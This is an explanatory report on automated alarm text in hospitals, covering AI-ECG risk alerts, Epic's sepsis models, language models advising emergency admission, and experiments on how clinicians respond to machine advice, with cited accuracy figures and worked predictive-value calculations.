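# Automated Alarm Text in Hospital Decision Support: ICU and Cardiology Recommendations, and Who Should Act on Them

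## What automated alarm text is and how it enters a patient's care

Automated alarm text is wording that hospital software generates to warn staff that a patient may need urgent attention. It appears in test reports, electronic records and messages to doctors' phones. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG) have printed their own diagnoses for decades. Newer machine-learning models, called AI-ECG, use the same recording to estimate the patient's chance of having a disease or of dying.

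In an invented example, a 71-year-old in hospital for surgery has a routine ECG, and the report recommends the intensive care unit (ICU): "High risk. Recommend ICU admission and cardiology consultation." The circumstances are fairly ordinary. A large trial in Taiwan tested an AI-ECG that predicts death, and the recordings included those of older patients who needed surgery, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The doctor may have ordered the ECG without any such risk in mind. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* uses the term "opportunistic screening" for software that searches a routine recording for disorders the doctor was not looking for.

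Several people might see the line, and it is not clear from the wording which of them should act. The ward nurse who recorded the ECG can check the patient's pulse and blood pressure and call a doctor, but cannot admit anyone to intensive care. The junior doctor on call may never have met the patient. The attending surgeon is the senior doctor in charge and the responsible clinician, meaning the one who answers for the patient's care when the alarm fires, but may be in the operating theatre until evening. A cardiologist might come across the line while checking the day's ECGs, and the ICU team might hear of it second-hand by telephone. The patient might read it on an online portal before any of them reaches the bedside.

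### From measurement to response

Eight steps lie between the recording and a change in care. The table compares the constructed case with the Taiwanese system. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested that system on 15,965 patients under 39 physicians in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. The message comes from the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*.

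| Step | Constructed case | Trial in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Routine ECG on a surgical ward | ECG in the emergency department or on a ward |
| Model or rule | Unnamed | Deep-learning model that predicts death from any cause |
| Score | Not shown | Risk as a percentile of the overall population |
| Threshold | Not shown | 95th percentile |
| Wording | "High risk", plus two instructions | High risk of mortality, plus a request to attend to the patient "intensively" |
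| Delivery channel | A line on the report | Smartphone message with a link to the ECG |
| First recipient | Whoever opens the report | The attending physician |
| Response | Unspecified | Left to the physician |

People made the decisions in the middle of that table, including where to set the threshold. They set it at the 95th percentile for the overall population, which one person in twenty exceeds. About 10 percent of emergency and ward patients exceeded it because they are sicker than that population, as Lin and colleagues explain. A hospital that records ECGs on 200 such patients a day should therefore expect about 20 alerts. With a lower threshold, the hospital would catch more of the patients who are going to die, but it would also call doctors to more who are not. The share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value) would normally fall.

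Makers of conventional ECG machines face the same choice. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, a Japanese task force (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) says developers may sometimes set their criteria a little broadly because they fear that a missed diagnosis will do serious harm. One of the task force's cases shows why that fear is reasonable. A 50-year-old woman had dizziness and a heart rate of 35 beats a minute. The machine reported a mild conduction delay, but she had a complete block and later received a permanent pacemaker.

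Somebody also wrote the sentence, since a risk score doesn't include a recommendation for an ICU bed or a cardiologist. In the constructed case, a vendor or a hospital committee attached that recommendation to a number, and could as easily have attached a request that a named doctor examine the patient. Somebody must also choose the first recipient, the person or team to whom the alarm goes first. Lin and colleagues sent theirs to the attending physician. The constructed report has no addressee, which is also a choice, though perhaps one made without noticing.

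### Flags, recommendations, notifications and actions

A flag is alarm text that states a finding or a risk without saying what to do, but it can still affect a patient's care. One example from the Japanese machines is "Brugada syndrome suspected", which refers to a heart-rhythm disorder that carries a risk of sudden death. Katoh and colleagues report that a slight abnormality in one or two ECG leads can trigger the phrase. Staff who know the disorder is dangerous, but don't know how easily the machine produces this flag, may then ask for a specialist immediately when none is needed.

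A recommendation specifies an action, such as the two in the constructed report. In a more familiar hospital example, an alert advises a doctor to prescribe preventive treatment for a patient at high risk of blood clots, but the doctor still has to write the prescription.

With an automatic notification, software calls someone to assess the patient without a person first deciding whether to call. The Taiwanese message is an example, since the system sent it as soon as the score passed the threshold. Other hospitals send these notifications to a rapid response team, whose members assess deteriorating ward patients and usually have critical care training.

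An automatic action goes further, because the software itself places an order, referral or transfer request, which stands unless someone cancels it. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of such orders at 11 US hospitals. The record system ordered a palliative care consultation, a specialist visit about symptoms and quality of life, for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, and doctors could opt out. Of the patients with the default order, 43.9 percent received the consultation, compared with 16.6 percent under usual care. The National Institute on Aging notes that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10 percent of the orders, so cancellations explain little of the gap between orders and visits. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more palliative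 staff to handle the added work.

An algorithm can also select the patients, as in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), where it identified 562 outpatients with advanced cancer. Doctors who declined the default order had to give a reason. The consultation rate was 44 percent, compared with 8 percent under usual care.

One way to tell the four apart is to consider what happens if nobody responds. A flag, a recommendation, or an automatic notification leaves the 71-year-old's care as it was, although the notification also makes a phone buzz. An automatic action puts a transfer request in the queue, and the ICU may start preparing a bed.

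That is also why summoning a reviewer differs from deciding on admission. An unnecessary summons takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, and the doctor can then carry out a clinical review, in which a qualified person checks the alarm against the patient and the record before care changes. An admission commits a bed and requires information that an ECG does not hold. Guideline Central's *ICU Admission, Discharge, and Triage Guidelines* suggests that, under ideal conditions, hospitals admit patients strictly on their potential to benefit from intensive care, which is different from their risk of death. In the Taiwanese control group, a high score was associated with later death from cancer as well as from heart disease, and an ICU can do little about advanced cancer. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality* (Tsaban, Harari and colleagues,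 2026) describes a model that predicts death within a year, which is a poor guide to whether a patient needs intensive care tonight. Most flagged patients also survive. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a newsletter summary of the Taiwanese trial, reports that 23 percent of flagged control patients died.

In a French trial that used no alarm software, recommending ICU admission and deciding on it were separate steps. Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality*, randomized 24 hospitals, and in one group asked doctors to recommend ICU admission for every critically ill patient aged 75 or over who met the entry criteria. The emergency physician had to call the ICU physician, who had to examine the patient at the bedside. The two then decided together, taking into account what the patient or family wanted. About four in ten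 patients in this group did not go to an ICU, despite the standing recommendation to admit them.

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* make no recommendation on whether a formal scoring tool should replace that conversation when beds run short, because evidence is lacking.

### Where the words come from

The oldest source is the fixed statement, a phrase chosen from a list that the manufacturer stores in the machine. Rules about the shape and timing of the ECG waves determine which phrase is printed. One widely used program prints "normal" or "otherwise normal", the two phrases studied in *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* quotes two others in use, "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed".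 Laboratory systems work in a similar way. If a patient's blood creatinine has risen by more than a set amount, the system can add a comment that acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden fall in kidney function, is possible. A hospital can read the whole list of phrases in advance, but Katoh and colleagues complain that manufacturers do not disclose many of their algorithms, so users cannot easily find out why a measurement went wrong.

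A template is a prepared message with blanks, which software sends when a risk score crosses a threshold. The Taiwanese alert had a blank for the patient and a link to the ECG. Here too, a committee can approve the wording beforehand. The weakness is that every patient above the threshold gets the same wording, whether their score is just over the 95th percentile or at the very top.

A language model writes free text, composing new sentences in response to the material it receives, so a hospital cannot approve a complete list of its messages in advance. The model might summarise the 71-year-old's record accurately and then add a recommendation that no one at the hospital had discussed. There is little evidence on using such text as an alarm. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review of trials, includes only one study of a language model as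 a diagnostic aid. In that study, 50 physicians worked through standardised cases, and the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The study tested reasoning on paper and did not examine what happens when a model's sentence appears in a patient's report without anyone requesting it.

A reader cannot tell which of these sources produced the constructed line, so they cannot tell whether anyone checked the words "Recommend ICU admission".

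### What an unnecessary escalation costs

Escalation means moving a patient to more intensive care through a rapid response call, a specialist consultation, an ICU transfer or an invasive procedure. Some escalations caused by a false alarm may be more than a nuisance, because it is doubtful that the extra attention makes the patient safer.

ICU admission means constant monitoring, far more nursing time than a ward can give, and often tubes in veins, arteries or the bladder, each of which can cause bleeding or infection. *Characteristics, Outcomes, and Cost Patterns of High-Cost Patients* gives the average daily cost at an Ontario teaching hospital as $4,186 in the ICU and $1,492 in an acute care bed. Demand for ICU beds often exceeds supply, according to *Triage decisions for ICU admission* (2016), an international task force report. In the French trial, no ICU bed was free in 19 percent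 of the cases where doctors recorded availability. If the 71-year-old takes the last bed without needing it, a sicker patient may have to wait in the emergency department or travel to another hospital.

The extra care also doesn't reliably improve survival. In the French trial, the recommendation raised ICU admissions from 34 to 61 percent. After adjusting for the fact that patients in that group were sicker at the start, Guidet and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths at six months (relative risk 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.14), and deaths in hospital were higher. Their patients were critically ill and had a median age of 85. A stable 71-year-old with an odd ECG is younger and less sick, and arguably has even less to gain from an ICU bed.

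Observational studies suggest the same. Dong Chang and Martin Shapiro examined 156,842 hospitalizations at 94 hospitals for four conditions that often lead to intensive care but don't always require it. According to LA BioMed's *Higher ICU Usage Led to Increased Invasive Procedures and Costs*, hospitals that used their ICUs more did more invasive procedures and had higher costs, but their mortality was no better. In Japan, *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit* compared matched heart failure patients in hospitals that had only ICU beds with those in hospitals that had only high-dependency beds, a level between ward and ICU. In-hospital mortality was 12.7 and 12.8 percent, and the ICU patients cost about $1,900 more. These comparisons cannot rule out hidden differences between hospitals. They also cover patients whose need for intensive care was debatable, so they are not evidence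 against it for someone who cannot breathe unaided.

A cardiology consultation seems to use few resources by comparison. A specialist reads the record, examines the patient, and often orders blood tests or an ultrasound of the heart. The main burdens are the specialist's time, which other patients are waiting for, and any further care the tests lead to. A surgical patient may stay extra days or have an operation postponed while the team investigates a borderline result. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application*, a study of an ECG-reading app, warns that false positives can lead to unnecessary investigations and interventions. Katoh and colleagues describe a healthy 37-year-old man with no symptoms whose ECG at an employment check-up came back as "acute myocardial infarction", a heart attack. Such over-diagnosis was the error they met most often, and they say it leads to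 needless urgent consultations.

However, a missed emergency can be fatal, so Guideline Central's text favors some overtriage, meaning the admission of some patients who turn out not to need it, over undertriage. That preference is defensible when a doctor has examined the patient, but it is weaker support for software that has analyzed only an ECG.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Staff can mishandle alarm text in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow machine advice when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, the junior doctor might find the 71-year-old comfortable, with normal blood pressure and an ECG unchanged from last year's, but request the ICU bed anyway because the report recommends it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to become less attentive to alarms after many unhelpful ones. After seeing the line nine times in a week, each time a false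 alarm, the same doctor might not go to the bedside the tenth time, when the patient is bleeding internally.

Physicians interviewed for *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* worried about false alarms and about inexperienced colleagues who might rely too much on the machine. One distrusted the printed interpretation so much that they did not use it. Experience probably explains part of this difference in trust, since a doctor who reads ECGs confidently can check the printout against their own reading more easily than a novice can.

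A hospital can easily have both problems at once, and a low threshold makes both worse. It produces more false alarms, which can lead doctors who trust the alarms to escalate care unnecessarily and doctors who are weary of them to stop reading the text.

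## Accuracy studies: how often the text is wrong

Researchers usually measure the error rate of alarm text by comparing output the software has already produced with something they trust more, such as an expert's reading of the same ECG or the patient's later course. Most of these studies report sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag.

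Accuracy studies can measure how often the text is wrong, but not whether the errors harm patients. When a machine prints "acute myocardial infarction" on a healthy man's ECG, the researcher counts one false positive, whether his doctor crossed out the words or sent him for an invasive heart procedure. Misread ECGs have led to treatment, but the evidence for this comes from incident reports. An overall error rate also counts a missed heart attack the same as a trivial misdescription.

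### Printed ECG statements

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compares 159,630 automated reports from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles with the final versions that physicians approved. A rule-based program from GE wrote the automated reports between 2011 and 2023, and physicians changed 31.3 percent of them. The rate was 42 percent in 2011–12, later peaked at 48 percent, and fell to 18 percent by 2023. Better software may explain much of the fall, but the researchers could not separate its effect from those of staff turnover and changes in hospital practice. Eight physicians read about half of the sample, so the overall rate partly reflects their habits.

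Many of the edits removed phrases that can trigger an escalation. Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" (heart-attack damage to the front wall of the heart) from 44.6 percent of the edited reports that contained it, "inferior infarct" (damage to the underside) from 32.0 percent, and "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 90.3 percent. Overall, they removed terms about heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart 7,290 times and added them 869 times, so the program's errors on this subject were mostly false alarms. But the program tended to miss long QT intervals, and physicians had to add "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports. The QT interval reflects how long the heart takes to recover electrically after each beat, and a long one can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

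These deletion rates come only from the 49,889 reports that physicians edited. If a physician accepted "anterior infarct" and left the report unchanged, that report is not in the calculation. Physicians must therefore have rejected a smaller share of all printed infarct statements than 44.6 or 32.0 percent. The paper's abstract omits this qualification, so a reader could easily mistake the figures for the program's overall false-alarm rate.

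*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) made a stricter comparison, using ECGs from 526 adults in Poland with cardiovascular complaints. Trained medical students read each ECG, and two cardiologists checked the readings without seeing the machine's text. The machine, from a different manufacturer, was wrong on 39.5 percent of the recordings. In the 193 recordings whose errors the team classified, the machine missed an abnormality in 112 and reported one that wasn't there in 111. Some recordings had both errors.

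The machine wrongly reported signs of poor blood supply to the heart in 31 patients and missed them in 43, about 6 and 8 percent of everyone in the study. The paper gives 16 and 22 percent, which are shares of the misread ECGs. The error rate was 46 percent for patients aged 60 and over and 32 percent for younger patients. The 71-year-old in the constructed case would belong to the older group. In one example, a pacemaker was controlling an 85-year-old man's heartbeat, and the machine reported a rhythm disorder called atrial flutter. A doctor who had not seen his medical history might have started to treat it.

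The rates of 31 and 39 percent measure different things. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as an edit, even when a physician only tidied up a phrase, which raises their figure relative to the true error rate. But the Los Angeles physicians could see the machine's text, and a hurried or trusting reader may let a mistake stand, which lowers the figure. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of reports, compared with 41.5 percent for those with 16 to 23 years, although the most experienced group changed only 28.4 percent. The Polish cardiologists worked without the machine's text. Their patients also had heart complaints, and so probably more abnormalities for a machine to get wrong, while the Los Angeles sample included ECGs from every part of a hospital. The two rates therefore don't show that one manufacturer's program is better than the other's.

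A hospital deciding which printed phrases may trigger a call needs the error rate for each phrase. The Los Angeles data suggest that these rates vary enormously, so neither overall rate is much help.

### How many alarms are correct

A doctor looking at an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the prevalence of the condition (the share of patients who have it) as well as on the software:

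Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An AI-ECG model from Taiwan looks for a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a sensitivity of 72.4 percent and a specificity of 89.1 percent on data held back from the model's training.

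Suppose a hospital runs the model on 1,000 patients and 5 percent of them, or 50, have the condition. The model flags 72.4 percent of the 50, which is about 36 people. It also flags 10.9 percent of the 950 who don't have it, which is about 104. About 36 of the 140 alarms, or 26 percent, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for two other prevalences.

| Patients with low ejection fraction, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are correct |
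|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 107 | 6 | 12% |
| 50 (5%) | 36 | 104 | 14 | 26% |
| 150 (15%) | 109 | 93 | 41 | 54% |

The software is identical in all three rows. A doctor on a cardiology ward, where many patients have weak hearts, might reasonably find it useful, while a colleague on a surgical ward with few such patients might accurately report that it is wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

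Results on a working ward will differ somewhat from those in the table. In a randomized trial by Tsai and colleagues, the model flagged 8.9 percent of 13,631 inpatients. At a specificity of 89.1 percent, it would have flagged 10.9 percent even if none had the condition, so it must have been more specific on these wards than on the earlier data.

Results elsewhere can also be less favorable. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations, which test a model on patients from outside its development data. Across 101,875 patients, comparable models had a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 79 percent. At 5 percent prevalence, they would produce 43 true alarms and about 200 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about 18 percent of alarms would be correct.

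*Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* describes a model with the opposite balance between missed patients and false alarms. It found only 46.1 percent of the patients with a low ejection fraction, but 53.2 percent of its alarms were correct. The model would be a poor choice for ruling out heart disease in these women, though a hospital that wanted few false alarms might accept it.

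### Sepsis scores

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had tested it widely.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the first Epic model. This measure, often used to summarize risk scores, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. In one validation of 38,455 hospitalizations, published in 2021, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases while producing alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalizations.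 Alerts on a random 18 percent would have caught about 18 percent of the cases, so catching 33 percent was better than chance but a poor result for that many alerts.

One likely weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version uses a different type of model and is trained on each hospital's own data, whereas the first used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve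 was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

Most of the newer version's alarms were still false. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, missing the other 40 percent. At that setting, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the first version. This roughly halves the number of patients staff must assess to find one case.

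Those percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to respond at a particular moment. Wong and colleagues found that one in every 24 to 69 scores above the threshold preceded sepsis within four hours. A hospital can reduce the burden by silencing repeat alerts for some hours after the first, but it would still need to decide how staff should respond to a warning that is usually wrong in the short term and somewhat more often right over the whole stay.

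The model gave some useful notice in the patients it correctly flagged, with the median alarm coming 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. But the study left out septic patients who fell ill in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score then. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the model's real coverage is lower than 60 percent.

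The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss most of its cases. Old results remain relevant, since Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations still used the first version and 95 used the second.

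### Language models that advise admission

Unlike a sepsis score, a language model can recommend the next step in a patient's care. Several teams have compared such recommendations with doctors' decisions.

*Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* (Yıldırım, Aykut and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the records of 221 emergency patients in Türkiye whose breathing problems were serious enough for a chest CT scan and a lung specialist's opinion. The model had to choose between discharge, a ward bed and the ICU for three versions of each case, each with more information than the last. Doctors had admitted 173 of the patients and discharged 48.

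| Information given to GPT-4o | Sensitivity for admission | Specificity for admission | Admitted patients it would have sent home | Discharged patients it would have admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, oxygen data and blood gases | 76.9% | 56.2% | 40 | 21 |
| The same, plus laboratory results | 86.1% | 37.5% | 24 | 30 |
| The same, plus CT findings | 91.9% | 20.8% | 14 | 38 |

The version with the CT findings had the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity. It agreed with the doctors on 76.5 percent of patients. The doctors admitted 78.3 percent of the group, so recommending admission for every patient would have matched their decisions slightly more often. When this version recommended admission, doctors had admitted the patient in 80.7 percent of cases, which is close to the rate for the whole group, so the recommendation added almost no information.

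The ICU advice distinguished between patients better, but most of the recommendations for intensive care were also wrong. Given the CT findings, GPT-4o recommended intensive care for 48 patients, 14 of whom had gone to an ICU. It missed six others who had. The model did not receive blood pressure or breathing rate, which a doctor would want before requesting an ICU bed, so a fuller record might improve these results.

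A much larger study chose its patients less selectively. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 emergency cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki: GPT-5 in its Thinking and Instant modes, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3, Grok 4.0, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to assign an urgency level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient needed admission. The models were given the patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them.

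The models' admission advice differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 had a sensitivity of about 75 percent and a specificity of about 76 percent. Qwen 3 recommended admission more often, with a sensitivity of roughly 79 percent and a specificity of roughly 57 percent. GPT-5 Instant recommended admission for fewer than 25 percent of the patients whom doctors admitted. Its specificity was about 85 percent, and its agreement with doctors was close to random. GPT-5 Thinking also missed admissions more often than it recommended unnecessary ones.

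DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most closely with the doctors on urgency, with a weighted kappa of 0.467. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 is perfect, and the researchers regarded anything above 0.80 as strong. Some models also failed to follow instructions. Between 2 and 10 percent of answers were unusable, for example because the model named a clinic that the hospital doesn't have.

In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (August 2026) reported on GPT-5-mini and 228,104 children's emergency visits in California. The model read notes on two children at a time and chose the one it judged sicker. When one child in a pair was admitted and the other went home, it picked the admitted child 85 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the urgency levels staff had assigned. The model did at least as well as those levels at identifying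 the child who would die within 30 days or spend longer in an ICU.

GPT-5-mini showed a marked bias toward younger children when ranking two patients by urgency. When an infant was sicker than an adolescent, it was right 89 percent of the time. When the adolescent was sicker, it was right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. It was right 79 percent of the time when both patients were adolescents, so the problem was in comparing patients of different ages. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this bias.

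Both 2026 studies tested models from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. The studies cannot show how the newer models would perform, and the gap between GPT-5's two modes is a good reason not to assume that one model's results apply to another.

### Is the advice overcautious?

GPT-4o and Qwen 3 were overcautious in these studies, which is how people often describe language models in medicine. GPT-5 Instant was dangerously far from cautious enough about admissions, even though it rated patients as slightly more urgent than doctors did, on average.

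Defenders of a model that leans toward admission can argue that false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missed emergencies. The Turkish figures give that argument some support. With the most information, GPT-4o would have sent home 26 fewer patients whom doctors had admitted than it did with the least, but it would have admitted 17 more whom doctors had discharged. Most hospitals would probably accept that trade-off if the doctors' decisions were right.

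However, this depends on a group in which nearly four in five patients needed a bed. If only 100 of 1,000 emergency patients needed one, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they might not, the more cautious version would miss 15 fewer patients but advise about 319 more unnecessary admissions. That is 21 unnecessary admissions for each missed case avoided, which is hard to defend as an admissions policy.

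GPT-4o's advice to admit is easier to defend as a reason for a second look, since having a doctor check 21 borderline patients takes far less work than housing them on a ward. Yıldırım and colleagues similarly suggest using the model to double-check planned discharges. Of the 38 discharged patients whom GPT-4o would have admitted with the CT findings, 11 came back to the emergency department within 14 days. That might mean the model detected a danger that the doctors had missed, but the paper gives no return rate for the other ten discharged patients. Even if none of them came back, the rate for all 48 would be 23 percent, not far below the 29 percent among those the model would have admitted.

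Overcaution may also be partly avoidable, which weakens the case for tolerating it. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 cases from a Hong Kong emergency department. On its own, the model rated 28.8 percent of patients as more urgent than senior triage nurses did. When it could look up the local triage guidelines and similar past cases before answering, that share fell to 12.7 percent. It underestimated urgency for three patients, compared with four before, but these are too few cases to rule out a modest rise.

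With more information, GPT-4o recommended admission more often and DeepSeek-V3 overrated urgency less often. The type of information probably explains the difference. Laboratory results and scans gave GPT-4o more abnormalities that could count as reasons to admit, while guidelines and past cases gave DeepSeek-V3 examples of where local staff set the threshold for urgency.

### Why recommendations are harder to check than risk scores

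Checking a score that predicts death requires little more than the date of death, which hospitals record. Sepsis is less clear-cut. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic if their organs were failing around the time clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so the outcome partly depends on what clinicians suspected. The alerts were also live during the study, so an early warning that led to treatment that prevented organ failure would count as a false alarm.

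"Recommend ICU admission" is even harder to check for accuracy. The record shows whether the patient went to an ICU and whether they survived, but not what would have happened on the ward. If the 71-year-old goes to intensive care and leaves hospital in good health, the ICU stay may have saved their life or made no difference.

Researchers can compare the advice with what doctors did, as the Turkish and Greek teams did, but this only measures agreement. The comparison would give a perfect score to a model that reproduced all of a department's bad habits, and it would count correct advice as an error wherever the doctor had made a mistake.

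The alternative is to ask experts whether the action was appropriate, which takes a lot of work. For *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026), reviewers read 3,995 charts from four US health systems. The charts were sampled from patients whose scores on eCART, which warns that a ward patient may be deteriorating, had reached the top 5 percent. Reviewers first decided whether each alarm was real, and 2,480 (62 percent) were. Many kinds of decline count as deterioration, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the lower ones for sepsis. The false alarms included patients whose heart rate had jumped because they got out of bed.

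For each real alarm, the reviewers then wrote down which treatments would have been lifesaving. They could read later notes, including test results and the patient's response to treatment, which nobody at the bedside would have had at the time. The treatments they listed sometimes differed from those the patients received. At the hospital reserved for testing, reviewers judged that 231 patients needed a rapid infusion of fluid, but 46 of them never received one. A model trained only on the treatment records would have learned that those 46 patients didn't need the fluid.

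The researchers trained several models to predict which patients needed each of ten treatments, using the reviewers' answers as the standard. The average area under the curve was 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart's rhythm, a need that can be judged largely from the pulse. It was lowest, at 0.66, for drugs that prevent blood clots, and 0.67 for both breathing machines and drugs that support blood pressure. Patients who need a breathing machine or blood-pressure support will usually need an ICU, so the models did poorly on judgments that an automated "consider ICU admission" message would have to get right.

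## Experiments on how clinicians respond to machine advice

A wrong recommendation does little harm if the doctor ignores it. To find out how often that happens, researchers give clinicians written or simulated cases and vary the machine advice. Some participants see correct advice, others see wrong advice, and in some experiments a group sees none. The patient's details stay the same, so a difference between the groups' answers should come from the advice.

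The cases range from a short paragraph with an ECG to a whole simulated consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient aloud, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' submitted diagnoses matched wrong AI suggestions. Trials in hospitals would have to test whether real patients fare better or worse.

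These experiments leave out most of the difficulties of a night shift. Participants have no other patients waiting, they know someone is studying their answers, and their mistakes have no consequences. They also see few cases, often between 6 and 50. That is enough to measure automation bias but not alert fatigue, which takes weeks to build up.

### Wrong text on an ECG

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, tested 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at teaching conferences. The residents heard a brief case, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. For some, the ECG included an incorrect computer interpretation. The researchers did not strictly randomize who received this version.

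The wrong text had no measurable effect on how the residents read the ECG, but it affected the treatment they recommended. Thirty percent of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among residents who thought the ECG showed a poor blood supply to the heart, the figures were 54 and 25 percent. Southern and Arnsten conclude that a study of ECG readings alone will underestimate the effect of computer errors on decisions. They used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different for another patient.

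One possible explanation is that residents treated the printed text as a second opinion. A resident who suspected a problem but would otherwise have waited for more tests may have felt that matching text from the machine justified an invasive procedure.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) describes an experiment in which computer-generated diagnoses improved ECG readers' accuracy overall. But when readers saw a single proposal and it was wrong, their accuracy fell substantially. Alarm text usually contains a single proposal. Readers' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, so a hospital can't rely on doctors to notice which of their readings need a second look.

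### Recommendations and flags

The constructed report contains a flag ("High risk") and a recommendation ("Recommend ICU admission"). Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared these two kinds of wording in a different setting in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

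The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion in each summary. One group of participants had no AI advice. The other four groups saw output from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Two of these groups saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the other two saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

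Without advice, clinicians treated the men similarly. With recommendations from the biased model, the odds that they called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With flags from the same model, neither difference was statistically significant.

The table gives the odds ratio for following advice to call the police, with its 95% confidence interval. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the advice had no influence.

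| Wording and model | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

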